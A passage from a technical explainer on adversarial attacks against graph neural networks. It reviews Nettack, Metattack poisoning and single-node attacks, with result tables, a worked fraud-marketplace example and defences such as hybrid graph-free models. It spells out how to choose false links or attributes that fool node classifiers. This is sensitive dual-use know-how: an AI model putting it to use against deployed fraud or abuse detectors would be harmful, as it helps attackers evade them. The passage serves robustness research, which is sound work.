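The table shows the percentage of targets that each model still classified correctly. The models are the GCN, the Column Network (another graph neural network) and DeepWalk, which uses only the links.

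| Attack | GCN, Cora-ML | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PolBlogs | Column Network, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 | 84 | 82 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 2 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| Gradient, direct | 3 | 7 | 41 | 18 | 10 |
| Random links to other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 | 52 | 46 |
| Nettack, influencer | 67 | 62 | 86 | 68 | 59 |

The first row is below 100% because the surrogate, rather than these models, had classified all the targets correctly.

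On Cora-ML, random links to other classes lowered the GCN's accuracy on targets by 29 percentage points, while Nettack lowered it by 89 with the same budget. Most of Nettack's damage therefore comes from choosing the right changes. Access to the target matters even more. Although the influencer attack planned its changes, it left 67% of targets correctly classified, compared with 61% for random links attached directly to the target.

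Random links did far more harm on PolBlogs than on the citation networks, probably because PolBlogs has only two classes, so every false link favours the same wrong answer. The influencer attack did much less harm there, probably because the blogs have 27 links on average and the attacker controlled only five neighbours. Oddly, DeepWalk's score on PolBlogs rose from 63% to 91% under the influencer attack, which Zügner and colleagues do not explain.

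The figures also show that the attack transfers to other models, since it was planned against a surrogate that was not among the models attacked. Its success on DeepWalk is the most surprising, because DeepWalk learns in a completely different way and uses no attributes.

### Which targets and which changes

Changing edges shifted the surrogate's margin more than changing attributes did, as expected from the weights in the three-link example. Combining both worked best. On Cora-ML, where papers average 5.7 links, the combined attack needed an average of about three changes to produce an error.

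Nodes with many links were slightly harder to attack. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 0.3% among targets with one to five links, and from 100% to 5% among those with more than 100. These figures understate how much links protect a node, because the attacker's budget grows with the number of links, to 102 changes for a node with 100 links.

In *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculate the effect of adding a single link. They multiply the new neighbour's dissimilarity to the target by the weight a GCN layer gives that neighbour. This weight shrinks as either node gains links, so the most damaging neighbour has few links of its own and attributes very unlike the target's. They assume a single layer and a homophilous graph.

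By default, the attacker in these experiments knows the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues defend this as worst-case analysis, arguing that a reliable measure of a model's vulnerability has to assume a well-informed attacker. They also tested attackers who knew only the part of Cora-ML closest to the target and trained the surrogate on that part alone. The direct attack still did significant damage knowing only 10% of the graph, while the influencer attack needed 75% and more changes.

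The direct attack assumes that the attacker has a fairly realistic amount of knowledge but more access than they would probably have in practice. It is hard to imagine an attacker who could edit a published paper's citations and abstract, and a fraudster who can only register new accounts has fewer options than the attack assumes.

### Comparison with a model that ignores links

The experiment has no graph-free baseline. Random guessing among Cora-ML's seven topics would be right about 14% of the time, so a GCN with 1% accuracy is worse than guessing. But Nettack could also change the target's own words, which would hurt a graph-free classifier too. The size of the accuracy gap between a GCN and a graph-free classifier under the same attack is unknown.

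The influencer attack allows a cleaner comparison because it should hardly affect a graph-free classifier, which uses the neighbours' words only if those neighbours are among its training papers. Nearly all of the drop from 90% to 67% therefore comes from using neighbour context. It is hard to tell whether 67% is still better than ignoring the links. In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, the graph-free network classified 64.4% of its Cora targets correctly, but those were different targets.

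### Whether the true label survives

Nettack is open to the objection that a node with mostly new neighbours may also have a new correct label. A person can look at an altered image of a cat and confirm that it still shows a cat, but nobody can confirm by looking at an altered graph that a node's correct label is unchanged.

Gosch and colleagues use a simple swap to show that Nettack's degree test can miss a change in which topics are linked. The swap starts with a link between papers $i$ and $j$, both on one topic, and another between $u$ and $v$, both on a second topic. It replaces them with links from $i$ to $v$ and from $u$ to $j$. Every paper keeps the same number of links, so the degree distribution is identical, but both links now join papers on different topics. Enough of these swaps would turn a homophilous graph into one where linked papers are mostly on different topics.

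Gosch and colleagues tested how often attacks within the usual budgets change the correct answer. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes, with link probabilities of 0.63% within a class and 0.15% between classes. Each node therefore had roughly three links to its own class and one to the other, about the same as a paper in Cora. They varied how informative the attributes were. Then they added new nodes one at a time, attacked their links and compared trained models' answers with those of the best possible classifier, which is given the probabilities and the other nodes' classes.

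Each link to a class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by 0.63/0.15, or about 4.2. At the middle setting, where the centres of the two classes are one standard deviation apart, all of a node's attributes together provide on average only about a third as much evidence as one link. A typical node has three links to its own class and one to the other, a lead of two, so three false links to the other class are usually enough to reverse the odds.

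The measured figures at that setting agree with this:

| False links added | Nodes for which the best classifier's answer changed (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 66.6 |
| Number of existing links plus 2 | 99.4 |

The last row uses Nettack's budget. Nettack's own edits changed the answer for 90.1% of nodes. When attributes were so informative that links were almost unnecessary, simply adding false links at that budget changed the answer for only 9.1%.

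Gosch and colleagues take the best classifier's answer as the true label, but the true label could instead be the class each node was originally given. In their synthetic graphs, a coin toss fixes that class before the node gets any links. Editing the links afterwards changes the most reasonable guess about the class, but not the class itself. On that reading, the attacker has forged evidence, and the 99.4% means that even the best possible classifier would be fooled unless it allowed for forgery.

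On this second reading, the figures also suggest that about two false links per node would erase even an ideal relational model's advantage over using attributes alone, in a graph with weak attributes and as few links as Cora. Without an attack, the best classifier is right 91.7% of the time using attributes and links, and 68.4% using attributes alone. Two false links change a quarter of the answers it gives using both, which lowers its accuracy to between 66% and 68%.

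The second reading seems more natural for Cora-ML, as it does for the marketplace account, because a paper on neural networks is still about neural networks no matter what false citations someone adds to it.

### Over-robustness

A model can also fail by not responding to a change that should matter. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the best classifier has changed its own. They measured the share of each model's robustness that lay beyond that point, using an attack budget equal to the node's number of links.

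The share for a GCN was 30.3% when attributes were fairly uninformative (class centres half a standard deviation apart) and the attacker linked the target to nodes of the other class with attributes similar to the target's. Such neighbours barely change the GCN's average, because it uses their attributes and not their known labels. Including the known labels in the prediction reduced the share to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy.

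Under Nettack the share was 11.4%, and only 6.0% when the class centres were one standard deviation apart. The GCN's prediction usually flipped before the best classifier's did, so Nettack produces errors that a better model would have avoided. The label objection therefore applies mainly to changes made after the prediction has flipped. Nettack's experiments use the full budget on every target, so the 1% figure doesn't show how many targets would have been misclassified with a smaller budget. The average of three changes on the surrogate suggests that many would have been.

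Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without the degree test on a second kind of synthetic graph, whose degrees do follow a power law, and the test again made almost no difference to the over-robustness they measured.

A graph-free network is the extreme case because no edge change can alter its prediction. It therefore looks perfectly robust, but with centres one standard deviation apart, 28.4% of its robustness under Nettack was over-robustness. This is a fault under the first reading of the label, though an operator worried about forged links would consider it protection.

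Real graphs have no best classifier to compare with, but the pattern on Cora-ML is similar. When Gosch and colleagues linked papers to similar-looking papers from one other class, it took more than ten false links to change a GCN's prediction for the median paper with a single citation. They suspect over-robustness in the most resistant quarter of the papers and think the vulnerability to attacks like Nettack comes from the least resistant quarter. The same GCN can appear very fragile or very robust, depending on which neighbours the attacker picks.

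### Undefended GCNs in recent tests

A plain GCN is still vulnerable to Nettack. In *GJDNet*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on Cora without attribute changes. The undefended GCN's accuracy fell sharply once the attacker changed more than two edges per target, though they show this only as a curve. They also found that attacks on homophilous graphs tend to add links between nodes with dissimilar attributes, which agrees with the analysis by Fang and colleagues.

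In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested a GCN on synthetic graphs made up of communities. They varied the share of links that lead out of a node's community, and retrained the GCN after Nettack had changed two or four edges per target. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Links leaving the community | No attack | 2 changes | 4 changes |
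|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71 | 50 | 15 |
| 2% | 100 | 64 | 12 |
| 4% | 100 | 62 | 10 |
| 6% | 100 | 61 | 93 |
| 8% | 100 | 57 | 80 |
| 10% | 100 | 57 | 71 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the high values in the last column to the more varied links in those graphs, which they think make the GCN more robust. That doesn't explain why the GCN did worse on the same graphs with two changes than with four. A greedy attack keeps its first two changes when it adds two more, so the second pair should rarely restore correct predictions. The last three figures in that column need checking before anyone relies on them. The results for two changes are much more consistent, and the GCN classified only 50% to 64% of targets correctly in each of the six graphs.

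## Altered training links that make a GCN worse than a classifier without links

Nettack alters the graph separately for each target. An attacker may instead want a single altered graph that makes the model misclassify as many nodes as possible. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) introduced a poisoning attack that does this in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, and later studies call it Metattack. They describe graph convolution's use of neighbours as a core strength that is "also a major vulnerability".

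### How false links produce bad weights

Poisoning can even harm nodes whose neighbourhood is entirely unaltered. Suppose the marketplace model averages the scores of an account and its neighbours, multiplies the mean by one learned weight, and predicts fraud if the result is positive. It trains on two labelled accounts, a fraudster and an honest seller. The fraudster and its accomplice each score +1, while the seller and its honest partner each score −1. The means are therefore +1 and −1, so training produces a positive weight.

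The attacker now gives the labelled fraudster three honest trading partners and the labelled seller three fraudulent ones. The fraudster's mean becomes (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2 and the seller's becomes (−2 + 3)/5 = +0.2. Training has to make the weight negative to fit the labels. The model then classifies every ordinary fraud ring as honest and every ordinary seller as a fraudster, although the attacker added only six links, none of them near those accounts.

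A real GCN has thousands of weights and many labelled nodes, so the attacker needs a systematic way to find such links. Metattack looks for an altered graph $A'$, within the budget, that solves

$$\max_{A'}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*, A') \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta, A').$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is its error on the labelled nodes, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is the error the attacker wants to raise. The problem has two levels because every candidate graph leads to different trained weights $\theta^*$.

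The attacker wants errors on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their labels. The attacker can instead raise the error on the labelled nodes, since a model that can't fit its training data will probably do badly elsewhere. Alternatively, the attacker can train a model on the original graph and use its predictions in place of the missing labels when measuring the damage. Using predicted labels worked better on average. Zügner and Günnemann also gave the attacker the true labels for comparison. With 5% of the edges changed, this made the attack stronger on the political blogs but not on the two citation networks, so keeping the labels from the attacker gives little protection.

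### Differentiating through training

Cora-ML has almost four million pairs of papers, and a budget of 5% of its edges allows 399 changes, so trying every combination is infeasible. Metattack instead treats the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting normally fixed before training, such as the size of each training step. It lets each entry $a_{uv}$ of the adjacency matrix take fractional values and calculates the meta-gradient, which is the rate at which the error after training would change as that entry increases.

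Training starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and repeatedly moves them downhill, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A').$$

After $T$ steps, an entry of the matrix affects the attacker's objective in two ways:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{d a_{uv}} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial a_{uv}}}_{\text{with the weights fixed}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{d\theta_T}{d a_{uv}}}_{\text{through the weights}}$$

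The first term is the effect of the link on predictions by a model that has already finished training. The second is the effect of having trained on the link. To calculate it, the attacker differentiates every training step in turn:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d a_{uv}} = \frac{d\theta_t}{d a_{uv}} - \alpha\, \frac{d}{d a_{uv}} \nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A').$$

The starting weights don't depend on the graph, so this derivative begins at zero and builds up over the steps. Zügner and Günnemann simulated 100 steps of a similar procedure on the same simplified GCN that Nettack uses for planning.

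A link either exists or doesn't, so the attacker converts the slopes into scores for whole changes:

$$S(u,v) = (1 - 2a_{uv})\, \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{d a_{uv}}.$$

The factor in brackets is 1 for a missing link and −1 for an existing one, because deleting a link lowers its entry. Metattack flips the pair with the highest score, provided the change passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without links. It then simulates training again from new random weights and repeats until the budget runs out. The scores are only estimates, because a slope poorly predicts the effect of a whole flip.

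The method's memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the basic version to graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. Another version needs far fewer computing resources because it drops the second term of the meta-gradient, but it hardly works. With 5% of Cora-ML's edges changed, it raised a GCN's error from 16.6% to 17.2%, while the full method raised it to 24.5%.

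### Error rates

The tests used the same three graphs as Nettack's, with labels for 10% of the nodes. After each attack, Zügner and Günnemann trained new models on the altered graph and measured their errors on the other 90%. They compared Metattack with DICE, which randomly deletes links within classes and adds links between classes. DICE has an advantage over Metattack because it uses every node's true label.

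The table shows the percentage of nodes that a GCN misclassified.

| Graph | Attack | No changes | 1% of edges | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | DICE | 16.6 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| Cora-ML | Metattack | 16.6 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 |
| Citeseer | DICE | 28.5 | 28.4 | 28.9 | 29.7 |
| Citeseer | Metattack | 28.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 |
| PolBlogs | DICE | 6.4 | 7.7 | 11.2 | 14.4 |
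| PolBlogs | Metattack | 6.4 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 |

These effects are much smaller than Nettack's, which left the classifier with 1% accuracy on its targets, but Nettack could make several changes for each target, whereas changing 5% of Cora-ML's edges means about one change for every seven papers. When this attack changed only 1% of edges, it had almost no effect on the two citation networks.

About 87% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were of the two kinds that DICE makes, mostly new links between papers on different topics. Since DICE does so much less damage, the topics of the linked papers can't explain Metattack's success. Zügner and Günnemann compared the added links with ordinary ones by the distance between the two papers, their number of links and the link's centrality in the network. They found only a slight tendency to connect distant papers with few links, and left the reason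 for Metattack's success an open question.

The attack also harmed models that the attacker hadn't simulated. DeepWalk, which uses only links, misclassified 59% of the political blogs after the attack changed 5% of the edges. The two classes are similar in size, so this is worse than tossing a coin. It looks rather like the effect of the reversed weight in the marketplace example.

### Damage from the weights and damage from the links

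A poisoned graph can cause errors by distorting the weights during training or by giving the trained model false neighbours. To separate these effects, Zügner and Günnemann trained one GCN on the original Cora-ML graph and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed, then tested each model on both graphs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Graph used for prediction | Weights trained on the original graph | Weights trained on the altered graph |
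|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 52 |
| Altered | 83 | below 50 |

Almost all of the damage came from the weights the GCN learned from the altered graph. A GCN trained on the original graph lost only two points when it predicted from the altered one, while the GCN trained on the altered graph still performed badly with every false link removed. An operator could have avoided most of the harm by training on a trustworthy older copy of the graph, but cleaning the graph after training would have helped very little.

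False links can still harm some finished models. Metattack chose these links for their effect on training, and an attacker who faces fixed weights would choose others. Other models can also be more sensitive than a GCN. In *Less Is More*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained several models on clean graphs and applied Metattack's changes only at prediction time. On Citeseer, GraphACL fell from 73.6% to 20.5%, while PolyGCL stayed at about 71.8%.

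### Where the break-even budget lies

Zügner and Günnemann compared the graph models with logistic regression on the papers' words alone. The GCN and the Column Network both did better than this baseline on the original Citeseer graph, but worse than it after Metattack changed 5% of the links (188).

Citeseer is an easy case for the attacker, though. The two models started at about 71.5% and ended at 65.4% and 67.8%, so the baseline without links must have been between 68% and 71.5%. The links therefore added less than four points, and a small drop was enough to cancel that gain.

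*β-GNN* (Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues, 2025) gives enough figures to estimate the break-even budget on other graphs. Its experiments used Metattack as a poisoning attack that changed only edges, with labels for 10% of the nodes. The graph-free baseline was an ordinary neural network. Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often have different labels. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last column assumes that accuracy falls linearly between the measured points.

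| Graph | Graph-free network | GCN, no changes | GCN, 10% of edges | GCN, 20% of edges | Break-even budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 62–64 | 83.6 | 74.8 | 58.7 | about 17% |
| Pubmed | 84 | 87.1 | 81.2 | 77.2 | about 5% |
| Chameleon | 48 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 51.5 | above 20% |
| Squirrel | 34 | 58.4 | 47.5 | 42.7 | above 20% |

On Cora, 17% is roughly 870 links. On Pubmed, the links add less than three points before the attack, so the attacker needs to alter a much smaller share. The figures for the Wikipedia graphs are less reliable. Zhao and colleagues used filtered versions of both because the originals contain duplicate pages that leak information from the training set to the test set. Aslan and colleagues' page counts match the unfiltered versions, in which links may look more useful than they are.

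The budget also depends on the model and the version of the data. GPRGNN, a graph network that uses a form of PageRank to combine information from different distances, still had 69.2% accuracy on Cora with 20% of the edges changed, six points above the graph-free network. In Zügner and Günnemann's own test on Cora-ML, the GCN's accuracy was already down to 65.5% with 10% of the edges changed.

Aslan and colleagues also ran Nettack, again changing only edges, and compared the GCN with a graph-free network, which the original experiment had not done. On Cora, four changes per target lowered the GCN's accuracy on the targets from 80.4% to 60.1%, and five lowered it to 52.8%. The graph-free network stayed at around 60%, so about four changes per target were enough to eliminate the GCN's advantage. On Pubmed, about two were enough.

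Random damage is much less harmful than these attacks at the same budget, at least relative to a baseline network without links. In *Learning to Model Graph Structural Information on MLPs via Graph Structure Self-Contrasting*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) randomly added and removed edges before training. With 30% of edges changed, a GCN scored 63.8% on Cora, slightly above the baseline's 61.9%. They used fewer labels than Aslan and colleagues, so the two sets of numbers are only roughly comparable.

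An operator usually knows only that an attack is possible. On Cora, using links raises accuracy by 21.4 points if there is no attack and lowers it by 4.6 if Metattack has changed 20% of the edges. An operator who cares only about average accuracy, and must choose between a model that uses links and one that doesn't, should therefore use the links unless the chance of that attack exceeds about 82%. On Pubmed, where the gain is 2.7 points and the loss is 7.2, the threshold is about 27%.

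### Is the comparison fair?

The graph-free network was never attacked, and its accuracy on Cora varied between 62.3% and 63.5% only because of randomness in training. The comparison is a good measure of how much accuracy is lost by relying on links when an attacker can change them, but it can't show that attributes are a safer source of information in general.

When the attacker changes attributes instead, the result may be the opposite, as it was at small budgets in Torkamani's experiments.

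Zhao and colleagues' results also show how much the choice of attack matters. They built a model that averages the outputs of a GCN and a graph-free network. On Cornell, a small network of university web pages, its accuracy was 73.8% both without an attack and under each of four attacks on links. When the attacker could also change attributes and had full access to the model, accuracy fell to between 52% and 54%. Full access accounts for some of that drop, but a model that seems immune to link attacks can still be vulnerable to other attacks.

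Zügner and Günnemann also tried a combined attack on Citeseer, changing both words and links, with a total budget equal to 10% of the links. The GCN's error was 37.2%, slightly less than the 38.6% from changing links alone. An attacker with more options should never do worse, so the greedy search must have used some of its budget badly. They suggest that the problem is counting a word change the same as a link change, although a link usually has more effect. They didn't run the combined attack on logistic regression, which would show whether the words or the links are the weaker point.

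### Who could change a tenth of the links?

Ten percent of Cora's links is about 500 citations, scattered across the network. An outsider would have to insert references into hundreds of papers that other people have published and remove real ones from others. Someone with write access to the citation database could make these changes, but might find it easier to change the labels.

A marketplace fraudster has even fewer options. He can trade from his own accounts, but he can't create a sale between two honest users or delete a past one. Metattack's budget doesn't account for these limits. It also grows with the graph, so in a marketplace with a hundred million trades, a 10% budget would allow ten million changes.

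Link farms make the web probably the most realistic case for a large share of false links. But spammers built those farms to promote their own pages, without a shared plan to confuse a classifier, and DICE shows how much weaker an attack is without careful selection.

Metattack also requires extensive knowledge of the graph. In the main experiments, the attacker sees every node, attribute and link, and all the labels available for training. Zügner and Günnemann also tested an attacker who sees only 30% of the nodes, made up of the labelled nodes and a random selection of nodes around them. With 10% of the edges changed, this attacker raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% under full knowledge. They consider the attack effective even in this restricted setting, but on Citeseer the GCN's error rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%, which is within the margin of error.

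The 17% figure for Cora applies to an extremely powerful attacker. An attacker with less access would need a larger budget to do the same damage, and might not be able to do it at all.

### Combining a graph model with a graph-free one

If links help under normal conditions and hurt under attack, an obvious solution is to use both kinds of model. Aslan and colleagues' β-GNN trains a graph network and a graph-free network together and mixes their outputs:

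$$\hat{y} = \beta\, \hat{y}_{\text{graph}} + (1 - \beta)\, \hat{y}_{\text{graph-free}}.$$

The model learns the weight $\beta$ during training. Changing $\beta$ makes no difference at nodes where the two networks give the same output, so the model learns $\beta$ only from nodes where they differ. If false links make the graph network less reliable, $\beta$ should fall.

With 20% of Cora's edges changed, the hybrid that used a GCN as its graph network reached 68.6%, compared with 58.7% for the GCN alone and 63.3% for the graph-free network. The hybrid presumably did better because the two networks make different mistakes. On Pubmed it reached 86.3%, also better than either network alone. On Chameleon and Squirrel, it beat the GCN by about one point or less.

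The hybrid's losses on unaltered data were small but varied by dataset. Compared with the plain GCN, it lost 0.5 points on Cora and 2.5 on Chameleon, and gained 0.6 on Pubmed and 1.2 on Squirrel. When the graph network was a GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, the hybrid lost 3.4 points on both Chameleon and Squirrel.

Aslan and colleagues also propose $\beta$ as a warning sign, since it usually settled at different values for clean and altered graphs. They acknowledge that this isn't reliable. With a GAT on Pubmed under Nettack, the values overlapped even though the hybrid was far more accurate than the GAT alone.

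Their comparison with other defences makes the hybrid look somewhat better than it should, because the hybrid uses GPRGNN while most of the others use a GCN. With 20% of the edges in Cora changed, the GPRGNN version scored 74.8%, about the same as a GCN with edge filtering (74.1%), but the GCN version scored more than five points below the filter. They also did not test an adaptive attack, which could have targeted the attributes that the graph-free half depends on.

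Zhao and colleagues' hybrid loses more accuracy on clean citation data. It trains a GCN and a graph-free network to agree on unlabelled nodes, then averages their outputs. On Cora it scored 77.3%, while the 13 rival methods scored between 80.0% and 84.2%. But on several graphs where linked nodes often have different labels, including Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, it was more accurate than all its rivals even without an attack.

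Under Metattack, the model's accuracy on Citeseer barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.9%. But the attacker changed edges only after training, when the model's graph-free half had already learned to agree with a GCN on the clean graph and no longer needed the links. Zügner and Günnemann's Metattack does most of its damage during training. If the graph had been poisoned before training, the graph-free half would have learned to agree with a badly trained GCN.

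## GraphSAGE under attack by a single neighbour

Metattack spreads hundreds of changes across a graph, and Nettack usually makes several for each target. In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) studied a much weaker attacker, who can change only the attributes of one node near the target, not the target itself or any links. They tested the attack on both GraphSAGE and the GCN. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from the average over its neighbours, so one might expect it to resist this attack better than the GCN.

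One example is a social network that uses a graph-based model to find malicious users. An attacker opens an account, behaves normally and makes connections. Later the attacker publishes one odd but harmless-looking post, and the model misclassifies another user, blocking an innocent one or clearing a racist one.

### How the attacker chooses the words

The attack takes place after training, so the model's weights are fixed. Let $v$ be the target, $\hat{y}_v$ the model's original prediction for it, and $\eta$ the change to the attributes of the attacker's node. The attacker improves $\eta$ step by step:

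$$\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t + \gamma\, \nabla_{\eta}\, J\big(f(X^{\eta_t}, E, v),\, \hat{y}_v\big)$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $E$ is the set of edges, $X^{\eta_t}$ is the attribute matrix with $\eta_t$ added to the attacker's row, $J$ measures how far the model has moved from its original prediction, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The model averages the attacker's words into the target's representation, so the gradient shows which changes to those words would affect the target most. The search takes up to 20 steps and stops early if the prediction changes.

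In Cora and Citeseer a word is either present or absent, so each step flips the word with the largest gradient. In Pubmed and the Twitter data the attributes are word frequencies, and the attacker can change only a limited number of words, each by a limited amount. The method needs the model's gradients, though Finkelshtein and colleagues argue that an attacker could use those of a substitute model.

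The limits on the attacker's changes were meant to stay below what is normal for the data, but on Citeseer and Twitter they exceed the average. On Cora the attacker may change about 14 words, and the average paper has 19. On Citeseer the limit is 37 words against an average of 33. On Twitter it is 1,000 words against an average of 520, and each frequency may move by about eleven times its typical value. An account that used the full Twitter budget would hardly look normal, though the attack usually needs fewer changes.

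### Accuracy after one node changes

The table shows accuracy in percent. The last two rows are for a different attack, which changes one edge and no attributes.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GraphSAGE | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GraphSAGE | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 78.5 | 75.9 |
| Random node within two hops | 71.5 | 70.7 | 47.7 | 44.7 | 74.3 | 72.2 |
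| Random node two hops away | 76.5 | 76.3 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 75.5 | 72.2 |
| Neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2 | 57.5 | 34.5 | 29.8 | 66.0 | 43.6 |
| Node with the largest gradient | 64.4 | 56.2 | 37.5 | 28.1 | 68.5 | 46.5 |
| One edge of a random node | 70.5 | 62.9 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 59.7 | 64.2 |
| One edge anywhere | 29.7 | 48.9 | 11.9 | 40.4 | 15.3 | 64.7 |

GraphSAGE loses about as much accuracy as the GCN when the attacker's node is random, but it does worse than the GCN on all three graphs when the attacker can choose the node. On Pubmed, it then loses 32 points, compared with 12.5 for the GCN.

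The two models weight neighbours differently, which may explain the gap on Pubmed. Suppose a paper's only link leads to a paper with 20 links. One GCN layer gives that neighbour's words a weight of $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 21}$, or about 0.15, and the paper's own words a weight of 0.5. GraphSAGE ignores how many links the neighbour has, so this one neighbour makes up the entire neighbour average.

This attack can't affect a baseline that ignores the graph. Finkelshtein and colleagues didn't include one, but Kipf and Welling did, trained on the same number of labelled papers per class. It scored 55.1% on Cora, 46.5% on Citeseer and 71.4% on Pubmed. When the attack uses a well-chosen neighbour, GraphSAGE's accuracy is barely above this baseline on Cora and far below it on Citeseer and Pubmed. On Citeseer, even an attack through a random node pushes it slightly below the baseline.

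For Twitter, Finkelshtein and colleagues report results for the GCN but not for GraphSAGE. The graph has 95,415 users with 46 links on average, and the task is to identify hateful users. An attacking neighbour chosen at random lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 85.5%, and one chosen by gradient lowered it to 53.9%, give or take ten points. Rewriting the target's own words lowered it only to 80.1%, so the neighbour chosen by gradient had more influence on the prediction than the user did. This is possible because, for a user with 45 links, one GCN layer scales the user's own words by 1/46, about 0.02, and those of a neighbour with no other links by about 0.10. The paper doesn't give the share of hateful users in the test set, so it is unclear how much better 89.1% is than the accuracy of labelling everyone harmless.

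The attack weakens with distance. In a separate test on eight-layer models, accuracy rose as the attacker's node was placed farther from the target, and levelled off at four hops. Finkelshtein and colleagues suggest that the extra layers aren't needed and learn to pass on little of their input.

The attacker's choice of words matters as much as its position. Setting all the attacker's attributes to zero lowered the GCN's accuracy on Pubmed by only 0.7 points. The paper's claim that an attacker can force any label on any target is too strong. On Cora, a random attacker made GraphSAGE assign a chosen label to 9.8% of targets, and the neighbour with the fewest links did so for 20.1%. The paper also gives the average loss from a random attacker as 7 points in one place and 11 in another, while its four GCN results average 9.4.

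Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, add one new node instead of changing an existing one, arguing that attackers rarely have the access needed to change one. This objection is strongest when the attacker picks the node, since that means hijacking a particular account, and weaker for a random node, which could be the attacker's own account. Finkelshtein and colleagues also tried adding a new paper with a single link to the target, which cut accuracy on Pubmed to 10.1%.

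### One changed edge

In the edge attack, the attacker's node gains or loses one link. To choose the link, the attacker gives every existing link a weight of 1 and every possible new one a weight of 0, calculates the gradient for each weight, and flips the link with the largest effect. For a random node, GraphSAGE does better on Pubmed and the GCN does better on Cora. The Pubmed difference is doubtful, because another table in the paper lists the GCN at 65.1% instead of 59.7%.

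GraphSAGE looks much more robust when the attacker can change any edge in the graph, but this may be because the gradient is a poor guide to which edge to change. An attacker with this freedom should do far better than one restricted to a random node's links, yet does no better against GraphSAGE on Pubmed. If the gradient is the problem, the model is more vulnerable than these figures suggest.

Finkelshtein and colleagues' figures for a GCN attacked through one edge may be too pessimistic. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) compared seven attacks in over 453,000 experiments. They argue that the usual way of choosing targets leaves out many well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. They chose 50 correctly classified targets, including the ten with the most links and the ten with the fewest, and tuned every model before attacking it. With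 one changed edge and no retraining, the best attack made a GCN misclassify 32% of the targets on Cora and 35% on Citeseer, whereas Finkelshtein and colleagues' figures imply losses of about 63% and 83% of the correct predictions. The two studies also differ in their training data, so the choice of targets may not account for the whole gap.

### A separate channel for the node's own attributes

Multiplying two joined vectors by one matrix is the same as multiplying each by its own matrix and adding the results. With a mean over the neighbours, a GraphSAGE layer is therefore

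$$h_v^{k} = \sigma\Big(W_{\text{own}}\, h_v^{k-1} + W_{\text{nb}} \cdot \mathrm{mean}\big\{h_u^{k-1} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\big\}\Big).$$

All of the node's neighbours share one average, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the weight of the node's own data the way it would in a plain mean of the node and its neighbours.

In the marketplace example, let the score now be the account's own value plus the mean of its neighbours. The account has four accomplices at +1, and its own value is +1.5, which is strong evidence of fraud. After $k$ purchases from honest sellers at −1, the score is

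$$1.5 + \frac{4-k}{4+k}.$$

The fraction stays above −1, so the score remains above 0.5 no matter how many sellers the fraudster buys from. The plain mean, $(5.5-k)/(5+k)$, turns negative at the sixth purchase.

This protection depends on the account's own value. For a value $x$ between 0 and 1, the fraudster needs more than $4(1+x)/(1-x)$ purchases. At the original value of +0.2, he needs seven, compared with five for the plain mean.

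It also depends on the limit of −1 for each neighbour. If a new neighbour can have a value of −10, one is enough to make the plain mean negative (−0.75). The separate channel's score stays positive at 0.3 with one such neighbour, but falls to about −1.2 with two.

### Testing separate channels against false links

*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* gives a theoretical reason to expect this advantage and tests it on GraphSAGE and related models. Heterophily, the opposite of homophily, is the tendency of linked nodes to have different labels. For a simplified two-layer model on a homophilous graph, the paper proves that changing a single link raises the attacker's objective only if it makes the graph less homophilous, either by adding a link between nodes with different labels or by removing one between nodes with the same label.

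The paper then considers a layer that mixes the two sources in fixed proportions:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar{A}XW + \alpha XW$$

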